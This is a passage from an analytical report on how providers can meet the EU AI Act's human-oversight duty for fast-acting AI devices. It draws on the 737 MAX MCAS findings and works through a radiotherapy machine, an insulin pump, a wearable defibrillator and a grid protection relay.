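Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The rating relied on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to counter it, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off the stabiliser's electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

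Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but it made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor fault that could cause this. The pilots felt heavier controls, saw a wheel in the cockpit turn, and noticed the nose drop. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution.

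Three crews faced this combination, and they responded in different ways:

- The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight countered several nose-down movements before they cut off the motor. They switched it back on, saw the problem return, cut it off again and finished the flight with manual trim.
- The next Lion Air crew countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.
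- The Ethiopian crew appear to have cut off the motor, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The second Lion Air crew kept responding for minutes, so reaction speed alone does not explain these outcomes. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. Such alerts add to the workload and make it harder to tell which procedure to do first. The false sensor reading both triggered the dangerous action and made it harder for the pilots to diagnose, so the two failures were not independent.

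The assumption also affected the aircraft's design. A hazard's rating determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are. Because Boeing counted on the pilots to respond in time, it had to meet only the requirements for a "major" hazard. Under Article 9(5), a provider should instead reduce the risk through design before it considers what a person might do.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the regulator to:

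- make Boeing reconsider its 737 MAX assessments in light of all the alerts that could accompany a fault, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary;
- require the same of manufacturers of other large aircraft;
- notify foreign regulators, because they may have relied on similar standards;
- develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond to failures;
- build those methods into its regulations and guidance;
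- develop design standards for systems that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first;
- require such systems on large aircraft.

As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods had probably become available since then, but that manufacturers did not commonly use them and the FAA did not require them.

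The report's point about testing applies directly to AI devices. A manufacturer should simulate the cause of a failure as well as its effect. For the radiotherapy machine, this means making the detector fail and letting every resulting alarm sound, instead of only moving the beam marker on the radiographer's screen. The report is more limited as evidence about the crashes, because it relied on preliminary accident findings, and the NTSB stressed in its press release that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

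### Leaving out real-time intervention

Suppose the manufacturer develops a second version of the machine that delivers the whole dose in a tenth of a second, so that the patient has no time to move. Nobody could switch the beam off in time, because even the simplest human reaction takes longer. The manufacturer wants to sell this version without claiming that the radiographer can stop a misdirected beam. Its justification could have four parts.

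The manufacturer first has to show with evidence that real-time intervention is infeasible. The AI's millisecond speed proves little, because a fast computer can control a slow process. The manufacturer needs to measure how quickly the dose builds up, when the first sign of a tracking failure appears, and how soon the beam stops after somebody presses the button. It should take these measurements for each type of failure. A detector that drifts out of position over a week, for example, leaves plenty of time to act before the next treatment.

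The manufacturer must also consider slower designs, because it chose the speed that made intervention impossible. It could keep the normal dose rate, split the dose into short pulses with a check between them, or start with a weak test pulse and let the radiographer decide whether to continue. It does not have to wait for experimental technology, because the draft European standard on AI risk management defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research that is still experimental.

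Other forms of oversight have to replace the missing intervention. Before treatment, a doctor can decide whether the patient is suitable, and the radiographer can rehearse the tracking with the beam off. Afterwards, a physicist can compare the log with the plan. Since radiotherapy usually takes many sessions, the physicist may prevent a second error in the same patient. None of these measures can stop a misdirected beam during the tenth of a second, so the independent monitor and the limit on the beam's movement matter even more than in the slower version. The monitor would also have to react within a small fraction of that time.

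Finally, the manufacturer weighs the benefit against the residual risk. Suppose tracking failures would injure 0.1 patients a year with the fast version and 0.016 with the slow one. Suppose ordinary movements that the AI cannot follow would injure 0.5 patients a year with the slow version and 0.05 with the fast one. The totals are then 0.15 injuries a year for the fast version and 0.516 for the slow one, so the fast version is safer even though nobody can stop it. But if ordinary movements injured only 0.05 patients a year with the slow version, its total would be 0.066, and the fast version would be worse even if it eliminated those injuries. The manufacturer therefore needs good evidence on how often patients move as well as how fast people react.

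MDCG's answers support leaving out human intervention in some cases. According to the guidance, the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to address this in its risk assessment. Another answer in the same document calls for devices that allow human intervention in "critical decision-making processes", which seems to conflict with this. The two answers are consistent if a surgeon can decide whether the robot begins a critical step but cannot interrupt it when stopping would be more dangerous than finishing.

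### Does this turn a legal duty into a trade-off?

A critic could object that Article 14 is a requirement in its own right. If a manufacturer can leave out real-time intervention whenever its own calculation favours doing so, human oversight becomes just another factor to weigh against the benefits. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in the result, yet it estimates the benefits, chooses the acceptable level of risk and decides which slower designs were realistic.

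The objection is stronger for risks to fundamental rights than for risks of physical injury. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable bias or intrusion on privacy, and that weighing such harms against AI's benefits requires political and ethical judgement. A manufacturer can count misdirected beams, but it has no obvious authority to decide how much discrimination to accept in exchange for a faster service.

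The trade-off concerns only the form of oversight. Article 9(4) allows providers to strike "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures to fulfil those requirements", so the balance applies to how they fulfil the requirements, including Article 14, but they must still fulfil them. Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure compliance with all of them. A manufacturer that offered no meaningful human control before, during or after treatment could not make up for this with a favourable benefit calculation.

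The residual risk must also be acceptable. Teichmann concludes that companies should not deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level. Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but this excludes few of the risks from fast physical devices, because caps and independent monitors can reduce most of them.

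The reply is convincing as a reading of the law, but in practice much depends on who checks the calculation. A notified body will examine the radiotherapy machine before it goes on sale, and can ask why the manufacturer rejected a slower design. Providers that assess their own listed systems face no such questions before sale. They would be more credible if they asked independent experts to review their assumptions about human response.

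### The draft standard on risk management

CEN and CENELEC are developing a separate standard, prEN 18228, for the risk-management duty. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (May 2026), largely follows established product-safety practice. It takes its definition of a risk-management file from ISO 14971 and includes a hierarchy of risk control, the verification of control measures, and separate evaluations of individual and overall residual risk. Unlike ISO 14971, it covers fundamental rights and has an annex on how to set acceptability criteria for them.

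The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The radiotherapy manufacturer will therefore have to set its own limit to judge whether 0.016 injuries a year is low enough, and support that limit with evidence, for instance from comparable machines already in use. An annex covers the evidence behind such criteria.

The draft also incorporates another unfinished draft, on oversight, into its requirements. It cites that draft by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although the standards bodies have since moved oversight to prEN 18229-3. They will presumably correct the reference, but providers cannot yet be sure how the two standards will fit together.

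In Germany, the public enquiry on prEN 18228 ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the outcome is positive, CEN and CENELEC would address the enquiry comments only in the next version, under the accelerated procedure for AI standards. The first published version could therefore still contain any problem that commenters found with how the draft treats human oversight.

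## Three cases: an insulin pump, a wearable defibrillator and a grid controller

An automated insulin pump, a wearable defibrillator and a controller that disconnects faulty power lines can all hurt somebody by acting wrongly or by failing to act, but they leave people very different amounts of time to intervene. A dosing error by the pump may take an hour or more to become dangerous. A patient wearing the defibrillator has less than a minute to cancel an unnecessary shock. The controller should cut off a short circuit on a high-voltage line in about a tenth of a second.

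Each case assumes that the device uses AI as the Act defines it. Many such devices do not, and the boundary is disputed. Medical Device Developments, a trade magazine, argues that even an infusion pump that changes the dose within preset limits could meet the definition. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which suggests that simple designs do not. Some of the evidence below comes from devices that may not meet the definition. It shows how people respond to them, but a provider of an AI version would have to repeat the tests with its own product.

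### The automated insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose down. In a closed-loop pump, a sensor under the skin typically reports the glucose level every five minutes, and a controller sets the next insulin dose. If the controller uses AI, the pump is high-risk under the Act. The EU's device rules put closed-loop systems in class III, the highest risk class. A lawyer interviewed in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems* gives AI that regulates an infusion pump's dosing as an example of a safety component. Article 14 will therefore apply to new models from August 2028, unless the Commission limits it.

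The pump can give too little insulin, which makes the patient seriously ill over several hours, or too much, which can cause confusion, unconsciousness and death. Suppose a patient's glucose is 8 mmol/L at midnight and the sensor starts to read too high, so the pump gives 0.1 units more than it should every five minutes. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, 20 wrong doses over 100 minutes are enough to bring it down to a dangerous 3 mmol/L.

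The pump acts in a series of small steps that a person could interrupt, but insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it. Stopping the pump therefore has an earlier deadline than preventing the harm. Somebody who stops the pump after 100 minutes is too late to prevent the fall in blood sugar, but can still prevent the harm by giving the patient sugar, for example in juice, which may be the most useful remedy.

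### The Spanish guide's doctor

The oversight guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, uses a smart insulin pump as one of its two worked examples. In the failure it describes, a physical fault causes a wrong blood reading, the AI proposes an unsuitable dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor checking it. Under the guide's solution, a doctor must validate or adjust each proposed dose before the patient fills the pump with that amount and administers it.

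AESIA prefers this to letting the system act first and having a person reverse the action later, because harm to health can be hard to undo. It adds several other measures:

- The system has a mechanism for immediate deactivation, and the deployer has a plan for continuing treatment without it.
- The log records both the dose the system proposed and the dose the doctor chose.
- Staff manage alerts from the system and from the patient, and take special care after a software update.
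- A "forced error" mode proposes an unsuitable dose on purpose, to see whether the doctor catches it. The provider enables this mode only in test environments.

The approval step could work for a device that proposes a dose once or twice a day, but not for a closed-loop pump, which makes 288 decisions a day. A doctor who spent 30 seconds on each would need 2.4 hours a day for one patient and all 24 for ten. Each approval would also have to come within five minutes, day or night. A doctor working at that pace would probably start approving doses without looking at them.

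Waiting for a doctor's approval would itself be dangerous. One of the main advantages of a closed-loop pump is that it can reduce or suspend insulin when glucose falls during the night, and the patient could lose that protection while a request went unanswered. A provider could avoid this by letting the pump reduce doses without approval and requiring approval only for unusually large increases, although too little insulin also becomes dangerous after some hours.

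Even a doctor with plenty of time could miss a sensor fault. In the guide's example, the doctor checks the dose against blood values that the system itself collected. If a faulty sensor produced those values, the dose looks reasonable because the AI based it on the same wrong number. The doctor might notice an implausible value, which is what the forced-error exercise tests, but not a reading of 12 when the true level is 8. An independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test, would be more likely to catch this fault than a second opinion on the same data.

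AESIA says that its examples are not specifications for a real product and acknowledges that a person often cannot intervene in every action. Its recommendation also goes beyond what Article 14 requires. But its example does suggest a useful safeguard, because if the patient fills the pump only with an amount the doctor has approved, the pump cannot give more than that, whatever the AI decides. The pump would also need a lower hourly cap, since a whole day's insulin delivered at once could kill the patient.

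### When the patient is the one watching

In practice, the patient is the person closest to a closed-loop pump. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so a patient at home has no duties under Article 26. It is unclear whether the clinic that prescribed the pump is a deployer, since it does not operate the device. Nobody may have a clear legal duty to make sure that the overseer is competent, so the provider has to do more through design, training and instructions.

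Patients meet most of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose. They can suspend the pump or eat something, they can feel symptoms that the sensor does not measure, and nobody has a stronger reason to want the treatment to go well. The condition they meet least reliably is self-control, because low glucose impairs judgement and leaves them less able to intervene as it falls. A sleeping patient may not respond at all, and a young child depends on a parent.

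An alarm on a partner's or parent's phone can help only if it works when the patient's own alarm does not. Suppose the patient sleeps through 20% of alarms and the partner through 30%. If these failures were independent, both would miss 6%. But if the sensor reads too high, neither of them will get a low-glucose alarm.

A cap enforced by independent hardware protects the patient in that situation. If the pump in the example could give no more than one surplus unit during the hours insulin keeps working, glucose would fall from 8 to 5.5 mmol/L, which is safe. The cap would have to allow for meals, perhaps by requiring the patient to confirm a larger dose. Stopping all insulin is a safe state for a short time but not overnight, so a pump that detects unreliable sensor readings could return to a fixed background rate set by a doctor and wake the patient.

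The clinic chooses the glucose target and the limits in advance, and can later review a few weeks of data for repeated lows at the same hour. Randomised trials have generally found that closed-loop pumps keep glucose in the target range for more of the day than conventional pumps do, so a provider can weigh this benefit against the residual risk. The provider can infer little from those averages about how often patients catch a dangerous dose, and would have to test that separately, including at night.

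A provider could defend this arrangement under Article 14 because the patient and the clinic both have meaningful control, and most errors leave time to use it. The defence would be much weaker if the provider relied on a sleeping patient to respond to an alarm that uses the same sensor as the AI.

### The wearable defibrillator's countdown

A wearable defibrillator protects people who have a temporarily high risk of cardiac arrest. It monitors the heart through electrodes on the skin and gives a shock if it detects one of two dangerous rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, so the patient loses consciousness within seconds. In ventricular tachycardia (VT), it beats very fast but may still pump enough blood to keep the patient awake.

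ZOLL's LifeVest was the only wearable defibrillator on the European market at the end of 2024, according to *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024). It analyses heart rate and the shape of the heartbeat with a proprietary algorithm, which may or may not meet the legal definition of AI. The Jewel patch, a newer American device, clearly uses machine learning. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes its detector as a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. A similar device sold in the EU would be high-risk, since the device rules put automated external defibrillators in class III too.

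All these devices warn the patient before they act. Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, describe the LifeVest's sequence:

1. The device takes five or six seconds to recognise a dangerous rhythm.
2. It spends another ten seconds confirming it.
3. It vibrates, then sounds a loud siren, and a voice warns bystanders that a shock is coming.
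4. If the patient presses the response buttons, the device withholds the shock.
5. If nobody presses them and the rhythm continues, the device gives a shock, at the earliest 30 seconds after it recognised the rhythm.

The patient therefore has roughly 20 to 30 seconds to respond. Doctors can allow longer for VT, the less urgent rhythm. In the Berlin hospital that Dang and colleagues studied, the response time was 25 seconds for VF and usually 60 seconds for VT. The ASSURE, another American device, gives a shock about 40 seconds after VF starts and about 80 seconds after VT starts, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *ASSURE Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD) System*. The Jewel waits eight seconds at the end of its analysis only to give the patient time to respond.

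### Why the default has to be a shock

A wearable defibrillator that waited for approval before delivering a shock would fail the patients who need it most. Someone in ventricular fibrillation is unconscious and cannot approve anything, and every minute without treatment lowers the chance of survival. The provider cannot count on a bystander either, because about half of all cardiac arrests are unwitnessed, according to the FDA.

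The button solves this problem because pressing it also shows that the patient is conscious. A patient who can respond to a siren has enough blood reaching the brain to make a shock less urgent. A patient in VF cannot respond, so the device delivers the shock. An overseer's inability to act is normally a reason to distrust an oversight measure, but here it is evidence that the patient needs the shock.

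This works only if the patient presses the button. A bystander who pressed it to silence the siren could withhold a life-saving shock. Before the FDA approved the Jewel, it received usability tests with patients, bystanders and emergency crews, with at least 15 participants in each group. That is a small number for such an important assumption, because even if all 15 bystanders behaved correctly, we could be 95% confident only that more than about 82% of bystanders would.

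The wearer has no other way to stop a shock in time. The Jewel's phone app shows the device's status but cannot control the device. In a separate test, users following the printed instructions took an average of six minutes and eight seconds to remove the device.

### How often the devices shock people wrongly

An unnecessary shock hurts and can set off a fatal heart rhythm. Duncker, Marijon and colleagues (2025) provide the largest set of figures in *Sudden cardiac death in newly diagnosed non-ischaemic or ischaemic cardiomyopathy*. They followed 19,598 German patients using data from the manufacturer and clinical records. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reviews the wider evidence, including VEST, the only randomised trial of wearable defibrillators. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* covers a smaller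 European registry.

| Patients | Device | Inappropriate shocks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,598 in Germany | LifeVest | 0.5% of patients over about two months | Duncker and colleagues |
| 1,524 in the VEST trial | LifeVest | 0.6% of patients over about three months | De Sensi and colleagues |
| 781 in a European registry | LifeVest | 0.3% of patients over about two and a half months | *Protected risk stratification* |
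| 456 in Switzerland | LifeVest | None over about two months | Kovacs and colleagues |
| 134 in Berlin | LifeVest | None over about two and a half months | Dang and colleagues |
| 290 in the United States | Jewel | 0.36 per 100 patient-months | FDA |

The two studies with no inappropriate shocks are consistent with the others. If the true rate were 0.5%, only about two of 456 patients would be affected, and researchers could see none by chance. In the German study, 1.3% of patients received an appropriate treatment, so the device wrongly shocked about one patient for every two or three it treated correctly.

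These rates are low mainly because false alarms rarely end in a shock. The Swiss patients' devices produced 10,653 alarms. Of the 2,996 detections that lasted at least 30 seconds, only 111 were VT or VF, and most of the others came from interference such as poor electrode contact. The Berlin patients had 3,019 false alarms. They stopped 61% of them by pressing the button, and the other 39% ended without a button press.

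The Berlin patients prevented fewer than 1,842 shocks, because some of the alarms would have ended by themselves. Patients may also find these alarms easier to answer than others, because a loose electrode often results from movement, and people who are moving are usually awake.

### A patient as a number in the risk calculation

Kestra, which makes the ASSURE, tested more directly whether patients respond to alarms. Its *ASSURE Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD) System Instructions for Use* (2021) describe two early studies in which participants received shock alarms at random times, including during sleep. An alarm counted as missed if the participant didn't press the button within 20 seconds. Kestra used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 23.1%, as the missed-alarm rate and multiplied it by the false-alarm rate.

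In a trial with the shock function switched off, 130 patients wore the device for a total of 3,501 days, and it produced an estimated 0.00075 false alarms per patient per day. The calculation is then:

0.00075 × 0.231 ≈ 0.00017 inappropriate shocks a day

The estimated rate is about one inappropriate shock every 16 patient-years. Without the patient's intervention, it would be one every 3.7 patient-years. Kestra notes that the method probably overestimates the rate, because it assumes that the false signal lasts for the whole alarm.

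This is close to what a provider would need for its risk file under the AI Act. VDE counts human oversight among the risk controls that a provider must implement and verify, and Kestra's method includes a measured human failure rate in the calculation. That rate is also higher, and so more cautious, than the one in ten that HSE typically sees for plant operators. A provider that used the HSE figure would have underestimated unnecessary shocks by more than half.

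By the same figures, a better detector can achieve much more than the patient can. The patient reduces the rate of unnecessary shocks by a factor of about four. In Kestra's trial, the comparison rate of 0.29 false alarms a day was nearly 400 times the measured rate of 0.00075. The exact factor is uncertain, because the measured rate amounts to only about three false alarms in 3,501 days, but the order of priority in Article 9(5) clearly makes sense here.

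### When patients withhold a shock they seem to need

Patients also press the button during real arrhythmias. In the Swiss registry, they held off the shock in 89 of the 111 confirmed episodes. In the European registry, 22 patients withheld shocks in 47 episodes, 24 of which were sustained ventricular tachycardia.

By a simple count, the patients overseeing the device overrode it when it was right, but De Sensi and colleagues point out that the patients tolerated the rhythm long enough to respond and that some arrhythmias stop by themselves. They cite trials of implanted defibrillators in which waiting longer before treatment was safe. In one, a longer detection period and less aggressive settings cut the share of patients who received shocks in the first year from 17% to 9%, without increasing fainting from arrhythmias. This supports giving patients with VT more time than those with VF.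 But VT can turn into VF, so some of the withheld shocks may have been necessary, and the device has to keep monitoring after the patient presses the button.

Frequent alarms can themselves cause harm. One of the Berlin patients stopped wearing the device because of repeated false alarms and then suffered sudden cardiac death. Dang and colleagues also report that repeatedly cancelling alarms often made patients' hearts race from stress. Neither they nor Kovacs and colleagues found that people with more false alarms generally wore the device for fewer hours a day, so the death may not reflect a wider pattern. But the device protects patients only while they wear it, and of the 48 patients in VEST's device group who died, only 12 were wearing it at the time of death or of the event that led to it.

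Article 14(4)(d) allows an overseer to decide not to use an AI system, and for most systems that is the safest choice. But a patient who takes off a wearable defibrillator has no protection, so the provider has to explain the consequences and offer help with false alarms before the patient stops wearing it.

Doctors oversee the device over a longer period. They set the heart rates at which it reacts, and the LifeVest automatically sends recorded episodes to a network they can check, as described in *Sudden cardiac death while waiting*. If the recordings show repeated interference, the clinic can refit the garment. The manufacturer can look for rarer problems across many patients. Kestra's *Largest Real World Study of Wearable Defibrillators Confirms Strong Effectiveness and Safety* (2025) describes a registry of 21,612 American patients, set up to measure successful and inappropriate shocks.

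A provider would have a strong case that the patient's button satisfies Article 14(4)(d) and (e) for unnecessary shocks. That case is much weaker when a conscious patient does not respond, for instance because of deep sleep or hearing loss. Kestra warns that someone on a motorcycle may not notice the alert.

Missed detections are harder still, because an unconscious patient cannot correct them. The provider has to rely on the detector, on daily checks of the electrodes and battery, and on somebody nearby calling an ambulance. In tests on recorded heart rhythms, the Jewel's detector recognised 202 of 203 samples of coarse VF (99.5%).

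The evidence of benefit in the risk file is also weaker than the shock data suggest. VEST did not show that the device significantly reduced arrhythmic deaths, although many participants wore it too little for a fair test. A successful shock also does not always save the patient's life. De Sensi and colleagues note that six of the 20 patients who received appropriate shocks in the trial died within 90 days.

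### The grid controller's tenth of a second

When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a very large current flows through the fault. It can start a fire, destroy equipment, kill anyone nearby and destabilise the network. A protective relay has to detect the fault and open circuit breakers at both ends of the line, which typically takes about a tenth of a second. If the first relay fails, a backup usually acts a few tenths of a second later.

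Most relays follow fixed rules and are not AI. Solar and wind plants that feed the grid through power electronics supply less current to a short circuit than conventional generators do, so a relay that reacts only to a high current can miss the fault. A manufacturer may want AI because a trained model might recognise the fault's pattern.

Such a relay would probably be high-risk as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Article 14 would apply to it from 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than to the two medical devices. The manufacturer could assess the relay's compliance itself.

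If the relay misses a fault, the current keeps flowing until a backup acts. If it opens the breakers when there is no fault, customers may lose power and neighbouring lines have to carry more. Nobody can correct the relay's first response in time. Even the simplest human reaction would come about 0.15 seconds after the fault should have been over, and an operator would first have to work out which of several alarms mattered.

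The effects of a wrong trip can develop much more slowly than the trip itself. If a neighbouring line can carry the extra load for 15 minutes before it overheats, the operator can use that time to redirect power or reconnect the first line. The trip therefore belongs to the third timing situation, in which nobody can respond, but its effects may belong to the second. A provider should analyse the two separately, because nobody can intervene in the trip in real time, while such intervention may be the main safeguard against its effects.

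### Protecting the line from its own protection

The overseer needs a way to stop the AI without leaving the line unprotected. Switching off the only relay is unsafe because a slower backup would have to clear the next short circuit, and it might disconnect a larger area. The obvious solution is to keep a conventional relay running alongside the AI.

How the two relays share the decision affects both missed faults and false trips. Suppose each relay misses 1% of faults and trips wrongly once a year, and their errors are independent.

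| Arrangement | Faults missed | Wrong trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One relay alone | 1% | 1 |
| Either relay can open the breakers | 0.01% | 2 |
| Both relays must agree | About 2% | Almost none |
| Any two of three relays must agree | 0.03% | Almost none |

Letting either relay act suits a line where a missed fault could kill someone. Requiring both to agree suits a line that is a hospital's only supply route, but it doubles the number of missed faults. Requiring two out of three to agree limits both missed faults and unnecessary disconnections, but costs more. These figures don't hold if the relays share a faulty current sensor, because they may then all make the same mistake.

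A separate limit can stop a series of wrong trips. For example, independent hardware could block the AI after it has opened two breakers within a minute, until an operator re-enables it. EU rules already require something similar for trading algorithms after repeated executions. The conventional relays must still be able to trip breakers while the AI is blocked, because a storm can cause several real faults in quick succession.

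People have the most influence before the AI is given any control. The network operator can connect the AI to live measurements without letting it open a breaker, and compare its decisions with those of the existing relay. Engineers then investigate every disagreement. They can also replay recordings of old faults, decide which lines are suitable, and set the range within which control-room staff may change the settings. While the AI relay is in service, software can continuously check its sensors and communications and alert staff to a failure before the next fault.

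Later review is slow for a single relay. If a line has a fault once every two years, observing the 299 correct decisions needed to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence would take about 600 years. A network with 1,000 such relays would have 500 faults a year and reach that number in about seven months. Showing 99.9% reliability would require about 2,995 correct decisions, which would take the network about six years. The calculation treats the relays as interchangeable, so it could hide a problem that affects only one type of line. The manufacturer therefore needs recordings from all its customers and has to sort them by line conditions.

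A manufacturer could defend the AI relay if conventional protection remained in place and network staff had real power to restrict, disable and correct the AI. The relay would be hard to defend if the AI replaced every other form of protection. People could still change its settings after an accident, but the provider would be relying on one untested decision to prevent a death, and a conventional alternative might be available.

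### The three cases compared

| Question | Insulin pump | Wearable defibrillator | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it high-risk? | Yes, if the AI controls dosing | Yes, if the AI decides on shocks | Probably, if it opens breakers itself |
| What can go wrong? | Too much or too little insulin | An unnecessary shock, or none when the patient needs one | A missed fault, or a line disconnected for no reason |
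| How long is the time to harm? | Often an hour or more | About 20 to 60 seconds of warning before an unnecessary shock | About 0.1 seconds for the first action; possibly minutes for its knock-on effects |
| Who can intervene in time? | The patient or a companion; rarely a doctor | A conscious patient | Nobody for the first action; operators for what follows |
| What stops and limits does it need? | Hourly and daily dose caps; return to a fixed background rate | A button that withholds the shock; a shock by default if nobody responds | A conventional relay alongside; a block after repeated trips |
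| What review follows? | The clinic checks glucose and dosing records | Doctors check recorded episodes; the manufacturer pools data | Engineers examine every trip and missed fault |
| Can the provider defend it under Article 14? | Yes, with independent caps and tests of patients' responses | Yes for unnecessary shocks; less easily for missed ones | Only if independent protection remains and staff can restrict the AI |
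| What is the weakest point? | A sleeping patient whose alarm relies on the same faulty sensor as the AI | A conscious patient who misses the alarm, or an unconscious one whose arrhythmia the device misses | The first wrong action, which depends entirely on earlier testing that no outside body has to check |
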